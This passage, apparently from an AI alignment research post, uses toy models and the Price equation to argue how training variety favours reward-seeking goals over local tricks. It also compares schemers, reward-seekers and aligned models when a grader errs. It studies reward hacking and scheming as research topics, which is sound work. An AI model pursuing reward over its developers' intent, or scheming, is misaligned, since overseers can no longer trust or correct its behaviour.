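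More varied training could favour reward-seeking over tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose each training step in an environment multiplies the weight of every strategy that works there by 1.1, and each local trick starts out a million times as likely as reward-seeking. After 200 steps in one environment, both have grown equally, so the trick is still a million times as likely. If the 200 steps are split evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick grows about 7-fold, while reward-seeking, which works in all ten, grows about 190-million-fold. Reward-seeking ends up about 28 times as likely as each trick.

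*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model. In that model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

A preference for breadth often favours the same strategy as a preference for short descriptions. If each local trick takes 30 bits and a general strategy takes 5,000, the tricks for 200 environments take 6,000 bits, so the general strategy is shorter. For ten environments the tricks take only 300 bits, and a preference for short programs would favour them. But in the toy calculation, if each strategy's starting weight halves with every bit of description length, the general strategy starts far behind and its breadth still lets it overtake the tricks after about 40,000 steps.

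A strategy's breadth depends on which environments developers train on, so it can change while the strategy stays the same. Breadth therefore isn't a measure of complexity. It isn't specific to reward-seeking either. As a commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out, arithmetic is also useful in many environments.

A trait can also spread without helping to earn reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the *Price equation* from evolutionary biology, which in a simple form is

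$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}[w\,\Delta z].$$

Here $z$ is how strongly an output shows the trait, $\bar z$ is its average, and $w$ is the factor by which training changes the output's probability. Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader, and 60% of those are correct, compared with 40% of the others. If a training step makes correct answers 10% more likely and wrong ones 10% less likely, the share that mention the grader rises from 50% to 51%. This happens even if mentioning the grader doesn't help make an answer correct.

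In one experiment, the equation accurately predicted changes in a model's internal features over 20 steps of training on school mathematics. The experiment trained only later layers, so a feature's value on a given text couldn't change, which removed the equation's second term. The first term doesn't favour either of two goals that always earn the same reward, so any preference between them has to come from the second term, which this experiment didn't test.

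Breadth counts against a kludge, but it doesn't help with that comparison, because a schemer, a reward-seeker and a model that wants to do what its developers intend can all apply their goals in every environment. If the grader is wrong in one of the ten environments, the aligned model's goal grows in only 180 of the 200 steps, and the reward-seeker's goal gains on it by a factor of about 7. The ratio between the reward-seeker and the schemer doesn't change.
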